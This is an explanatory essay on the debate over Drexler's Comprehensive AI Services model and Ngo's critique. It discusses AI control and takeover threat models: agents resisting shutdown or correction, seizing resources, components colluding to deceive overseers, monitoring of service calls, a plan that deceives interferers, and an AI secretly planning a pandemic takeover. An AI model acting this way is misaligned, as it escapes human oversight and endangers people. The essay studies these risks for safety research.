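# Richard Ngo's "Comments on CAIS" and the dispute over AI services and AI agents

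## Drexler's model of AI services, January 2019

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, posted a short essay called *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* ("Comments on CAIS") on his blog on 12 January 2019. In it, he disputes Eric Drexler's forecast that superhuman AI will take the form of many limited services, each doing a particular job. Ngo thinks a single general-purpose agent would outcompete such a collection, and that the collection would itself come to behave like an agent.

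Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. He set out the forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of about 200 pages. He had circulated its parts as separate documents since December 2016. Ngo had discussed the ideas with him for months and appears in the report's acknowledgements. Drexler called the model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The Center for AI Safety, an unrelated organisation, has the same acronym.

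### The picture Drexler opposed

The idea of a runaway superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1966 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each generation could then build a cleverer one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Drexler's colleague, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined the dangers at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the version that most worried safety researchers, one AI system repeatedly improves its own design until nobody can match it. Drexler calls such a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent.

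Theorists usually modelled this agent as a maximiser with a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number. For each action a, the agent adds up P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. It then takes the action with the largest total. If U covers the whole future of the world, the agent's plans do too.

Even a modest goal can then have alarming consequences. Drexler recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, pointed out that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that whatever an agent finally wants, it will usually do better if it stays in existence, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Researchers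 call these convergent instrumental goals. An agent that pursued them would have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or correct it.

There were two arguments for expecting somebody to build such an agent anyway. Self-improving AI might produce one almost unavoidably, or developers might find the agent too useful to resist building. Drexler tried to answer both arguments with his model.

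### Improvement without self-improvement

At a workshop in Puerto Rico nine days before Ngo's post, Drexler presented *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides that summarizes the model as a series of questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating those tasks makes AI technology improve recursively, because better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. If the process continues far enough, it yields services for every task.

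Drexler presents the central step as a syllogism: advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, bit by bit; the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks; so advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research. He could point to early cases. By 2017 researchers had used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to find better designs for neural networks and better algorithms for training them. People still had to define what the search should cover, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

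Anyone who accepts the first premise must accept the conclusion, but the syllogism does not specify what form the automated research will take, and one agent could do all of it. Drexler therefore needs a second argument, based on how the work divides. Developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips are loosely connected jobs, and none requires competence at everything. Developers can automate each with a specialised tool. Combining all the tools in one autonomous system would add an engineering problem and, he argues, would not improve performance.

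In this picture, AI systems can improve without any system rewriting itself. One system builds or trains another, and developers test the product before releasing it as a fixed piece of software. Drexler thinks people tend to miss this possibility because humans become competent through their own practice, whereas machine learning separates learning from competence. His example is a fleet of self-driving cars. If N cars send their data to one development centre, experience accumulates N times as fast as it would for a single car, and the developer can spread the cost of training over all N. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with the fleet.

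Drexler thought basic AI research could run very fast with little human involvement, because it produces algorithms and components that do not act on the world until someone builds them into an application. He placed human guidance at that later stage, where finding out what the user wants is already part of the work.

### What a service is, and how services become general

The report defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", and the client may be a person or another program. Drexler calls it "typical of services" to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he similarly described the AI systems of the time as doing roughly what someone wants within such bounds. The definition doesn't require these limits, so a client can also ask for something with no natural end. An AI told to make as much money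 as possible for its owner is performing a task for a client, and Drexler counts money-maximisers among the particularly difficult cases.

A collection of narrow services falls short of general intelligence because someone will always want something that no existing service does. Drexler's model therefore includes a service that develops new services. Separate systems can perform the stages of this work: interpreting the request, asking for clarification, proposing a design, building and testing it, monitoring it in use, and upgrading it. Drexler wrote on his slides, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". He takes general intelligence to be the ability to acquire new capabilities, and in his model the network as a whole has that ability, so no single system needs it.

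Drexler said that anyone who believes an AGI agent could provide something CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as infeasible. This makes the model hard to criticize for what it can't do, because "comprehensive" services include every service an agent could provide. The model could still fall short on cost, speed or quality, and Ngo criticized it on those grounds.

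### The translation example

Drexler's standard illustration is machine translation. A translation system takes in a string of characters and returns another, which completes its job. Superb translation would require extensive knowledge, including chemistry for a chemistry textbook, history for a history book, and human motives for a novel. In the 2018 talk, Drexler imagined a translator with knowledge of everything in the world and everything about human beings. It would be superintelligent, but he saw no reason to call it an agent.

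The example distinguishes the breadth of a system's knowledge from the breadth of its task, which people easily confuse. Drexler supported the distinction with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating this sentence now. Gathering resources or guarding against shutdown would not help it achieve that goal and would only waste computation.

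Developers also did not have to define translation to confine a system to it. Google's engineers trained their translation networks on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and the data, the scoring rule and the limits on computing power fixed the task implicitly. This gave Drexler hope, because a common worry in AI safety was that developers would have to specify human wishes exactly before they could safely delegate a task.

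Translation is a favourable case, though, because the job is short, the product is text, and a bilingual reader can check it. Drexler left open how many other tasks are like this. His most ambitious test is biomedical research. Safety researchers had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody would hand over "cure cancer" as one task. Biomedical research is already divided into modelling, laboratory work, project management, peer review, clinical practice and regulation, and the law requires human oversight of some of it. Different AI systems could take on different parts. His reply is convincing about how people organise such work now, but he says less about whether AI developers would keep the same divisions when they no longer had to.

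### Why he thought services safer

Drexler's safety case rests mainly on bounded tasks. An agent has reason to acquire resources and preserve itself because its goal extends indefinitely into the future, but a system whose goal ends with the current task has no use for either. Combining such systems does not automatically recreate the danger, because a group need not maximise any utility function even if each of its members does. The members can compete, or one can be assigned to find faults in another's work.

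Drexler also argued that strong optimisation can narrow a system's abilities, whereas many safety researchers feared it would make systems more powerful and wide-ranging. Optimising for one purpose, he said, removes features that serve others, which is why a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Components under strong pressure to do a bounded task efficiently would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". For this to hold, the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and the scoring must penalise resource use and side effects. If extra abilities carry no penalty, or help with the task, there is no pressure to remove them.

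Drexler assumed that the inner workings of neural networks would remain hard to understand, so he looked for ways to control systems at the boundaries between their components. Developers choose what information each component receives, whether it keeps any memory between jobs, how much computation it gets and which other services it can call. They can also monitor the calls each component makes. A system that organises food production has ordinary reasons to use services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins would be a warning sign, even to an observer who cannot read the system's internal states.

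Drexler considered the objection that superintelligent components would collude to deceive their overseers. He listed conditions under which collusion tends to break down: many participants, different training histories, opposed objectives, no memory of earlier rounds, and a design in which one honest critic is enough to expose the rest. Developers would have to create these conditions deliberately, and he expected them to do so because rival proposals and independent criticism improve the quality of answers as well as their honesty.

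### "No compelling value"

The best-known claim in the report is the title of its twelfth section, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". The sentence beneath the title is narrower, comparing the practical usefulness of AGI agents with that of AI services. Drexler writes that because AI development services can already supply whatever services people want, there is "no compelling, practical motivation" to build self-modifying AGI agents, which would be harder to make and possibly dangerous.

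Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. An agent able to improve itself into a superintelligence must first be good at AI development. Developers who have a system with that skill can use it in their ordinary research before it becomes good at anything more dangerous, and that research then produces services for every purpose. He concludes that by the time anyone can build the superintelligent agent, AI services will already be doing the work it was meant to do.

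He added that the agent only looks simpler. Whoever imagines a single mind that can do everything has put the equivalent of a full research programme and a full range of services into a box and stopped asking how they work. On his slides he set the two models side by side, and the main contrasts were these:

| | Single AGI agent | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Distinct agents | Networked services |
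| Standard for judging actions | One global utility function | The objective of the task |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Completing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More effectiveness and focus |
| Source of recursive improvement | The agent improves itself | Automated research and development |
| Course of a takeoff | Autonomous and abrupt | Managed, potentially swift |

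Drexler's model depends largely on whether a combination of services can do the work as well and as cheaply as one integrated system. His evidence is the long record of software engineering and human organisations, in which specialists nearly always divide up complex work. But those specialists were all human, and there are limits to how much one human mind can learn.

He had another reason to doubt that competition would push people into handing over control. He accepted that AI would take over in air defence and high-speed trading, where slow decisions lose, but strategic decisions allow more time. An AI able to make excellent strategic decisions could just as well offer several excellent options and let a person choose, and he thought people in power would want to keep that choice.

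### What Drexler did not claim

Drexler accepted that AI agents are possible and useful. In the 2018 talk he called them "useful products", and a self-driving car fits his loose definition of an agent as a system that plans towards goals and interacts with the world. He objected to treating agents as the engine of AI progress.

Drexler wrote that so many people want to realise AGI that it will probably come about "unless actively prevented", and that advanced services would make it easier to build. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped that superintelligent services would exist first, so that people could use them to design defences and work on the control problem. That plan needs an interval between the services and the agents. Drexler expected one because he thought AGI agents would require conceptual breakthroughs and services would not. This is in tension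 with his admission that the services would make AGI easier to build.

Drexler also devoted a section to the risks that services themselves pose. Criminals and hostile states could use them. Some services would put people out of work or threaten their privacy, and others would be both seductive and harmful, like the systems that already make games more addictive. Connected services might also develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he asked for more research on the conditions that produce it.

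Drexler described the model on his slides as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It describes the AI of the late 2010s, when separate systems translated text, recognised faces and played Go, and projects that pattern forward. It also recommends that developers keep to the pattern. He called the match between forecast and recommendation fortunate, because people adopt safety measures more readily when these fit what they already do. The recommendation is therefore easier to follow if the forecast is right. If unified agents proved cheaper or more capable, developers could still build bounded services, but they would have to forgo the savings or the extra capability.

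## Ngo's argument and the first replies, January 2019

Ngo also published his essay as *Comments on CAIS* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had just posted a long summary of Drexler's report there, answered most of Ngo's essay point by point. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, questioned whether a world of AI services would be safe.

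### What Ngo conceded

Ngo accepted much of the forecast. He was "broadly sympathetic" to the idea that AI services will replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a superhuman AI, a single system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever training data are plentiful, without learning to reason in general ways. A system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. Society could then change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way safety researchers feared.

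Ngo's first version of this concession was weaker. He wrote only that services "limited but still superhuman in many ways" would come first, and a reader pointed out that computers had fitted that description since they beat people at arithmetic. Ngo called his sentence "mealy-mouthed" and rewrote it. He explained that the new version would be false if doing human jobs well turned out to require abilities close to those of a general AI.

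The dispute is therefore mainly about what comes after the early services. Ngo summed up his objection as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The dilemma does not rule out services that are strong enough to combine well but still bounded enough to trust, like Drexler's all-knowing translator. Ngo therefore needed to show either that useful services must take on broad, long-running tasks, or that a system built from narrower ones would lose to an agent. He made three claims, arranged so that a reader who rejects one can still accept the next.

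### Why the first superhuman system might be an agent

Ngo's first claim is that the first strongly superhuman system will most likely be an agent with open-ended goals. He argued from the example of humans, the only known general intelligence, who are individuals with open-ended goals. Evolution produced them through a vast, semi-random search, and Ngo suspected that AI progress had more in common with that search than with careful design. Humans also learned by acting in the world with few constraints, and many machine learning researchers hoped to reach superhuman AI similarly, by training agents in simulated worlds. A developer could sell such an agent's work as a service, but the agent would not have the bounds Drexler relied on.

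Shah thought the development of earlier technologies was a better precedent. Ngo answered that no past technology resembled either a unified agent or a distributed system capable of every human task. Shah called this "reference class tennis" and didn't pursue it, though he agreed that the evolutionary case deserved some weight. Another reader made the better reply that what a search finds depends on what it selects for. Evolution selected organisms that reproduced, and agents are good at reproducing. AI researchers select programs that make money or impress other researchers, so if services do that best, the search will produce services. On this view, we can't infer much from the human precedent until we know which kind of system people will want to buy.

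Ngo next argued that many complex tasks do not split easily into separate parts. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly the whole time. He had formed that impression through conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how a single service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

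A single essay is weak evidence, since co-authors and editors often divide such work, though doing so takes extra meetings and redrafting. Ngo's more precise point was about this inefficiency. He accepted that a general AI might consist of modules, but objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. He argued that developers would get better systems if they let training determine the modules and connections freely. End-to-end training, in which one system learns a whole task and finds its own internal steps, was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks. Ngo thought this was because people are not clever enough to know what the best cognitive structures look like.

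Drexler cannot easily drop the requirement, because his model needs each service to perform a specific, known task. Without that requirement, Ngo remarked, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe "in all the standard ways". Ngo was less sure that his objection applied to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training AI by repeatedly splitting questions into smaller ones. That proposal allows many layers of splitting that nobody can follow, as long as people can answer the smallest questions.

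Shah's reply did not address the argument about decomposition, though he largely agreed with it. In his own summary, he had described the lesson of deep learning as the success of end-to-end training in computer vision and language. He expected structured systems to come first because they tend to need less computing power, but he thought integrated systems would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build them. He meant only performance on the task itself, and thought structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

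A reader of Shah's summary described a case between the two models. One language-modelling service could supply a translation system, several text classifiers and a keyboard's autocorrection, and each of these could send its errors back to improve the shared model. Shah replied that the shared representation would become harder for people to read as it adapted to its users. This arrangement keeps Drexler's division of labour but weakens his plan to control the system by monitoring what passes between its components.

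Even if tasks divide neatly, separate services may duplicate one another. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. Ngo argued that if many services need similar faculties, combining the services in one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do. Drexler's service-developing services would have to build and train something for each new skill. A system that learned quickly could skip that step, and Ngo thought it would be the kind of general AI that safety researchers usually worry about.

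The size of the saving depends on how much the tasks overlap. One commenter proposed testing this by connecting the inner layers of two networks that do different jobs, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections. If it does, each network's processing is useful to the other.

Ngo's last reason for expecting agents was that people think in terms of individuals with goals, so researchers would be biased against a design without them, even if it was equally good. Shah found this weak because the researchers he knew thought about their systems much more concretely, and because AI had a long history of programs that were not agents, such as expert systems. Ngo replied that the whole field of reinforcement learning was an example of the bias. He said he would withdraw the point if, for example, most AI researchers took the prospect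 of general AI from supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) as seriously as general AI from reinforcement learning. Shah thought researchers had good reason not to, because supervised learning limited a system to human performance.

### The redundant chief executive

Ngo's second claim was that even if AI developed into the system of services Drexler described, that system would behave much more like an agent with an open-ended goal than Drexler expected. His first example was a company. If one AI gives the chief executive strategic advice that the executive cannot improve, and another AI carries it out just as well, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Ngo expected the narrow systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and thought its owners might well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". He reported that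 Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

Shah, like Drexler, thought people would hand over decisions that need quick responses to AI. He weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all important strategic decisions, at least until AI had helped with problems such as curing cancer and ending global poverty. He compared this involvement to his own use of Google Maps, whose directions he almost always followed after checking that they did not send him down a closed road. He thought companies run entirely by AI would not necessarily outcompete those that kept humans involved, because AI would do most of the thinking in both and a human check might add little delay.

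Ngo thought that being "in the loop" in this sense made no difference, because the AI would act on its own while a person stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI's role to that of today's chief executives and the humans' role to that of a board of directors. Shah replied that people have significant control over today's chief executives, compared with the control they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

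Shah is right that reviewing a finished plan can take little effort, but a review protects the company only as far as the reviewer understands the plan. Ngo's example begins with someone who can no longer improve on the plan, and a flaw in a ten-year strategy is much harder to spot than a closed road.

The later steps of the example are weaker. Competition may push the executive out, but the remaining systems need not merge or receive an unlimited goal. A board could give several separate systems budgets and targets for one year. Ngo's best support for the open-ended goal is his description of the job. He called chief executives "basically the most maximiser-like humans" because they have clear measures of success, can expand into new countries or influence politics, and must deal with arbitrarily unusual situations, such as a hurricane hitting a factory. If an AI did the job well, observers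 might have no idea whether it cared about moral limits or was only restrained for now by public opinion. Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but he saw a marked difference between that and a system that literally maximises a long-term goal.

### The overseer and the plan-maker

Unlike the company example, Ngo's other example does not depend on owners choosing to give up control. In it, developers have many bounded modules, each good at its job. Combining them for a new task is difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world, so the developers train an overseer service to do it for arbitrary tasks. If the overseer has goals of its own, it can use the modules to pursue them. The modules will give it broad capabilities, because the approach is only worth using if some combination of them performs well on most complex tasks.

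Shah pointed out that a service can have broad understanding, as translation shows. Ngo was worried about duration as well as breadth. He accepted that developers could train many services to be myopic, or focused only on the present task. But an overseer would have to carry out and monitor complex plans, so its training would probably need arbitrarily long episodes (the stretches of activity over which training scores the system).

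Episode length matters because of another exchange between Ngo and Shah. Shah had said that a service could be a perfectly rational maximiser if its utility function was bounded. Ngo asked whether such a service would seize extra resources if it saw a way to. He argued that if it would not, it was not maximising its utility function, and if it would, it seemed unsafe. Shah answered that it would, but that he meant a bound in time. He hoped that no system could take over many resources and use them before its time ran out.

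This hope depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose that acquiring more computers takes five days and reduces output by ten units, then adds one unit a day. A system that does this gains two units and loses ten on a seven-day task, but gains 95 and loses ten on a hundred-day task. A time limit may therefore make it pointless for a translator to gather resources without discouraging an overseer with a long project from doing so.

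Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, and Shah said he would make that argument too. Shah had already sketched how this might work in a discussion with Dai under his own summary. Dai had asked why someone could not connect a few services and get a general agent almost at once, leaving no time to prepare the defences Drexler counted on. Shah replied that bounded parts need not add up to a long-term optimiser. In his example, a plan-maker spends an hour producing a plan, and a plan-executor carries out the next step of a plan in progress. Both services are bounded, but together they can take on any long-term task. Shah said the combination would not have convergent instrumental goals.

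Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. Limiting the plan-maker to an hour of thinking would not stop it from producing a plan that takes years, deceives anyone who might interfere and ends in human extinction. A person who read the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry to build a general agent could remove the part that makes plans suitable for human readers and have the plan-maker write directly for the machine that carries them out.

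Shah withdrew his statement. He said the dangerous aims would still exist, but "one level up", as parts of the plan and not as aims of either service. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though at first he couldn't really say why. He later argued that people can inspect a plan that passes from one service to another, or check it against a model of what humans approve of, whereas the agent Drexler had in mind would be too opaque for either.

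Dai's case is more troubling for Drexler than Ngo's overseer because it needs neither a long training episode nor a service with lasting goals. Each part satisfies the definition of a service, and the danger comes from what someone asks for. The case also shows that dividing the work into services is useful because it creates a point where somebody can inspect the plan. That safeguard lasts only while developers keep the plan readable, and in his earlier argument about interfaces, Ngo expected developers who insist on readable connections between modules to lose to those who don't.

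Ngo and Shah largely agreed on where they differed. Ngo wrote that the need for long time horizons probably depended on how decomposable the tasks were, and Shah replied, "Agreed that decomposability is the crux." Almost any task can be split up somehow, but Drexler's model requires the split version to be about as good and as cheap as the integrated one.

Ngo's case is therefore mostly economic. Readable interfaces reduce performance, separate services duplicate the same faculties, and a redundant executive costs money, so in each case competition favours the arrangement with fewer safeguards. His points about the human precedent and researchers' bias are not economic, and the case would lose little without them. It depends mostly on the claim that divisions people can understand greatly reduce performance. Ngo's evidence for that claim in 2019 came from what he called "relatively simple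 tasks", which are much simpler than running a company or a research programme.

### Where safety research should go

Ngo was less confident of his third claim, that technical researchers should concentrate on agents with unbounded goals even if the first superintelligence is a system of services. He argued that someone will eventually be able to build such agents, and that global coordination is too difficult to be relied on to stop them. The agents would then overtake the services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves.

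Shah asked why agents would work harder than services to become more capable. Ngo said that an agent with long-term goals has its own reasons to do so, while services improve only when people tell them to, and people are cautious and slow. Shah was partly persuaded but did not think the effect was large. He said that people in 2019 were confident that AI development was not dangerous, so they were not being slow or cautious about it, and that they might treat the basic building blocks of AI services the same way.

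Ngo also gave a numerical argument for prioritizing research on the risks from agents. He thought that if both kinds of superintelligence exist, services are much less likely than agents to cause an existential catastrophe, and that large risks are usually easier to reduce by a large absolute amount. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. He allowed for an exception if research on the risks from services turned out to be significantly more tractable.

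The figures are illustrative and assume that agents will certainly exist. If the probability that anyone builds them is q, the first number becomes 5 × q, which is below 4.5 whenever q is less than 0.9. Ngo included this probability in the comments, where he wrote that agents are the bigger threat if they are ten times as dangerous as services and the chance that people eventually build them is more than 10%. If services are certain to exist and carry a risk r, agents contribute a risk of 10 × r × q, which is larger than r when q is above 0.1.

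Shah agreed that this was "literally true" and objected to what Ngo drew from it:

- If services carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, agents cannot be ten times as dangerous, because no probability exceeds 100%. The phrase therefore assumes that services are fairly safe, which was partly what they were debating.
- Most research helps either in a world where agents come first or in one where services do. A researcher needs to know how likely a particular world is.
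- People understand unlikely scenarios poorly, so much of the research aimed at them will be misguided.
- The comparison covers only the importance of each problem. By Shah's count one person was working on Drexler's model and tens to hundreds were working on agents, so an extra researcher might achieve more on services.

The second objection weakens Ngo's argument the most because it raises the question of whether agents or comprehensive services arrive first. Shah accepted that research should focus on agents if they arrive first. If services do, he thought it reasonable to work on making them safe and then use them to prevent or control the agents. Ngo doubted that services would become powerful enough, or coordination good enough, for that to work. He also expected people in a world with apparently harmless services to conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong. Shah put the chance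 of something along these lines at perhaps 5%, which he called a "completely made up number".

Ngo proposed a different sequence, in which services spread through every industry but never become good enough to do the hardest cognitive work, such as fundamental research. Separate research on general agents continues, and the agents eventually overtake the services. Shah thought this was a good model too, though not clearly better than Drexler's. Participants in the early discussion said little about which observations would distinguish the two models. *Background and questions*, a forum post that asked for the boldest predictions Drexler's model made for the next ten years, said that much of the debate had dealt with safety strategy and the allocation of resources.

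### The conclusion Ngo withdrew

Shah's plan and Ngo's arithmetic are both based on the assumption that services are the safer option, which Dai disputed. In his view, the safety of Drexler's model depends on which services arrive first, and the report had not examined this. Many services that increase risk can be narrow technical problem-solvers, while many that would reduce it, especially those meant to guard against failures in people's values and judgement, seem to need general reasoning at a high level. The dangerous services would therefore tend to come first. Dai concluded that a world of services is "actually quite unsafe, and hard to make safe", while general agents, though highly unsafe by default, might become safe with enough research.

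In the discussion under his own summary, Shah was more hopeful. He suggested services that would judge how disruptive a new technology might be, or whether a plan closed off too many future options. Dai asked how anyone would build them, since past technologies provide few examples to train on and a narrow system could easily miss what was new about the next one. He thought a general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but that AI would already have produced many risky technologies by the time one existed, and that the reasoner could replace many of the separate services anyway. Shah had no detailed answer. Dai gave no evidence that the risky technologies would come first, and he said himself that any prediction about the safety of Drexler's model should carry very wide error bars.

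His criticism led Ngo to revise the ending of his essay. Ngo had originally written that it "definitely seems worth investigating ways" to make modular, bounded AI more competitive and Drexler's scenario more likely. He retracted this, admitting that he had analysed it only shallowly. In the new ending, he writes that Drexler's model may be a good account of the early steps towards general AI but a worse one of the period that worries him most. He values it more as a research agenda than as a forecast, and proposes studying how systems of bounded parts might be safer, "or more dangerous", than the alternatives.

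## Drexler's answers and both men's later statements, 2019 to 2023

Shah introduced Drexler's report to a wider audience in January 2019 through the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research. He described the model but left out the criticisms from his longer summary, and added that he broadly accepted Drexler's view, which had long informed his own. He was less sure how it should change research. Preference learning, which infers what people want from their choices and judgements, and recursive reward modelling, which uses AI systems to help people assess other AI systems, would both help developers specify what a single service should do. Techniques that help with both agents and services are worth pursuing whichever arrives first, so the choice Ngo had posed between research on agents and research on services is less clear-cut.

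In the same issue, Shah summarised two of his own essays on whether people would build goal-directed AI, and some of his answers apply to Ngo's case. He thought the precedent of humans and other intelligent creatures having goals was a good reason not to build AI by evolution. He answered the argument that people will want goal-directed AI to serve their own goals by saying that only the combination of person and AI has to be goal-directed. He accepted that there were economic reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but said they lacked "the force of a theorem". Ngo didn't need a theorem, though, because somebody will probably build the more agent-like design if competition usually rewards it.

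### Drexler's emails to Shah

Drexler and Shah exchanged emails after the summary appeared, and Shah published edited extracts with Drexler's permission. In them, Drexler answers Shah and Ngo's objection that one system trained on a whole task will outperform a set of separate services. Shah recalled that many people, himself included, kept making this argument to Drexler, and he suspected that Drexler wrote the report's section on defending the world against unaligned agents in response.

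Drexler thought the intuition that agents must be more integrated, flexible or efficient came from an "illusion of simplicity", in which people picture the agent as a closed box and overlook the mechanisms inside it. An agent that can design a drug and then write the application for a clinical trial needs some mechanism to pass the chemical results to the part that writes, and to decide when each skill is needed. The same mechanism could presumably connect separate services too. Drexler suggested that services could exchange embeddings, the lists of numbers in which neural networks represent meaning, and that developers could jointly train services that often worked together. Another mechanism could match each new task to the services closest to it, including services that develop other services.

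This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only an agent can be integrated, but closer integration makes the system harder to interpret, as with the shared language model. Shah warned that it also becomes harder to work out what information a given service lacks. Some oversight would remain possible, because an observer who can't read an embedding can still see which service a system has called, though not the content of the request.

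Drexler also disputed how much end-to-end training could cover. This kind of training needs a task with a score at the end, so that developers can use errors in the result to correct all the earlier steps. Drexler argued that a broad set of capabilities contains many such tasks, each with its own inputs and results, and that nobody can train the whole set as one task. He thought the narrow systems of the time had misled people because their parts formed chains, with each part feeding the next. He thought a general system would look more like a network that was "more wide than deep".

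Drexler expected few direct links across that network. His examples of separate skills included organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning. Connecting a system's Greek to its orbital calculations improves its Greek little, so a developer loses little by keeping the two apart. He believed that this sparseness was inherent in the tasks and "quite independent of human cognitive limitations". Shah suspected that it came from human limitations, but said he didn't know how to argue for that.

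Drexler's examples favour his side because they are all subjects of study, whereas Ngo was concerned with faculties that people use in every subject. Greek and celestial mechanics share almost no facts, but a student of either needs to follow an explanation, remember it and notice mistakes. Drexler's answer to this kind of overlap was that several services could reuse the same component. He added that the component's good behaviour could carry over to each new use, so developers would not have to start again on safety. Reuse deals with Ngo's complaint about duplication, but Ngo had also said that a unified system might pick up new tasks as fast as people do, and a stock of shared components does not provide that ability.

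Shah thought this ability mattered a great deal. He agreed with Drexler that optimising a system for one task strongly constrains its behaviour. But humans can enter an unfamiliar field and soon perform well in it, and Shah thought the classic fears about AGI agents were about that kind of optimisation, which he admitted he did not understand well. Readers of his summary had also raised the essayist Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools because they can optimise more things, including their own thinking. Shah replied that some services could improve the thinking of other services, so Drexler's system would share the benefit. He still expected "lots of gains" from removing the boundaries between services wherever possible.

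### How much data integration needs

The underlying disagreement was about scale. Shah still expected integrated systems to overtake structured ones, but he now specified that this would require enough data, computing power and model capacity. Drexler noted that people solve large tasks in a structured way. Shah hypothesized that they have to, because their brains are too small and their experience too limited for an unstructured approach to be worthwhile.

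Later that month, in another issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he described an experiment by Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy and colleagues that showed the kind of effect he had in mind. The researchers compared three ways of choosing a robot car's actions as it drove alongside a human driver. The first assumed that the human was roughly pursuing some goal, inferred the goal, and planned around the actions it implied. The second trained a neural network to predict the human's actions without that assumption, and planned around the predictions. The third used reinforcement learning to choose the robot's action directly from the situation on the road, and did not work at all. The first method needed much less data than the second and coped better with changed conditions. Given enough data, the neural network overtook it, and did vastly better when the human's behavior was far from what the first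 method assumed.

Shah called this kind of effect a major reason for expecting modular systems first and integrated ones later. The result supports Ngo's claim that structure found by training eventually outperforms structure people specify by hand. It gives less support to the idea that boundaries between parts will disappear, because the winning predictor was a separate part that passed its output to a planner. The direct method, which had no such division, failed, but this is weak evidence for modularity because the researchers gave the other two methods an exact model of how the cars moved, while the direct method had to learn this from scratch. Shah warned that this made the comparison unequal.

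Two years later, when he reviewed his summary, Shah stated the claim more carefully. He said that every task has a threshold of data, capacity and computing power above which the integrated approach performs better under the conditions it was trained for, and that harder tasks have higher thresholds. Integrated systems therefore do best on tasks whose thresholds developers have passed, and structured systems do best on harder ones. As developers gain more data, capacity and computing power, integrated systems take over tasks from structured systems, while people find still more complex tasks for structured systems to do.

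If this is right, Drexler's model always describes the hardest things AI can do, and Ngo's objection applies to everything easier. Developers would carry out the most ambitious projects in readable pieces, which seems good for safety, but a task such as designing a pathogen stays dangerous even when it is no longer among the hardest. Once an integrated system can do it, needing structured systems for harder tasks doesn't reduce that danger. Shah expected his pattern to hold until AI reached human level and a little past it, "and after that who knows what happens". Ngo was most worried about that later period.

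### Opaque systems without long-term goals

The emails also led Shah to drop the phrase "monolithic AGI agent", which combined two questions. The first was whether AI systems would be opaque and integrated, on which he and Drexler disagreed. The second was whether opaque systems would pursue long-term goals. Shah was not sure that he and Drexler disagreed about this, since he found it reasonable to predict that such systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans.

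Ngo could therefore be right that integrated systems win and still be wrong about the danger. Shah had given a reason to think so in the discussion with Dai. He said that every technique then in use produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and that it was unclear how anyone would use these techniques to get very long-term planning. The one concrete and fairly plausible route he could think of was that powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment might produce a long-term planner because nothing else did well there. Shah did not know what Drexler thought of this scenario and complained that the report hardly engaged with it. The scenario is close to the path Ngo had described, in which researchers train agents in simulated worlds.

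Shah also worried about inner optimisers. Training rewards good performance, and a system with its own goal may perform well because doing so serves that goal during training. Under other conditions, the same goal could lead it to behave quite differently. A bounded task doesn't rule this out, because setting the task and the score doesn't let developers directly choose what goal the system develops.

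By the time of his review, Shah was more convinced of a related criticism. He liked Drexler's distinction between learning and competence and used it often, but he pointed out that an AI would not learn to take over the world by trying and visibly failing. It could make a plan involving a pandemic, read genetics textbooks, and act once it was confident of success. Freezing a network after training does not prevent this if the network can read and plan while in use.

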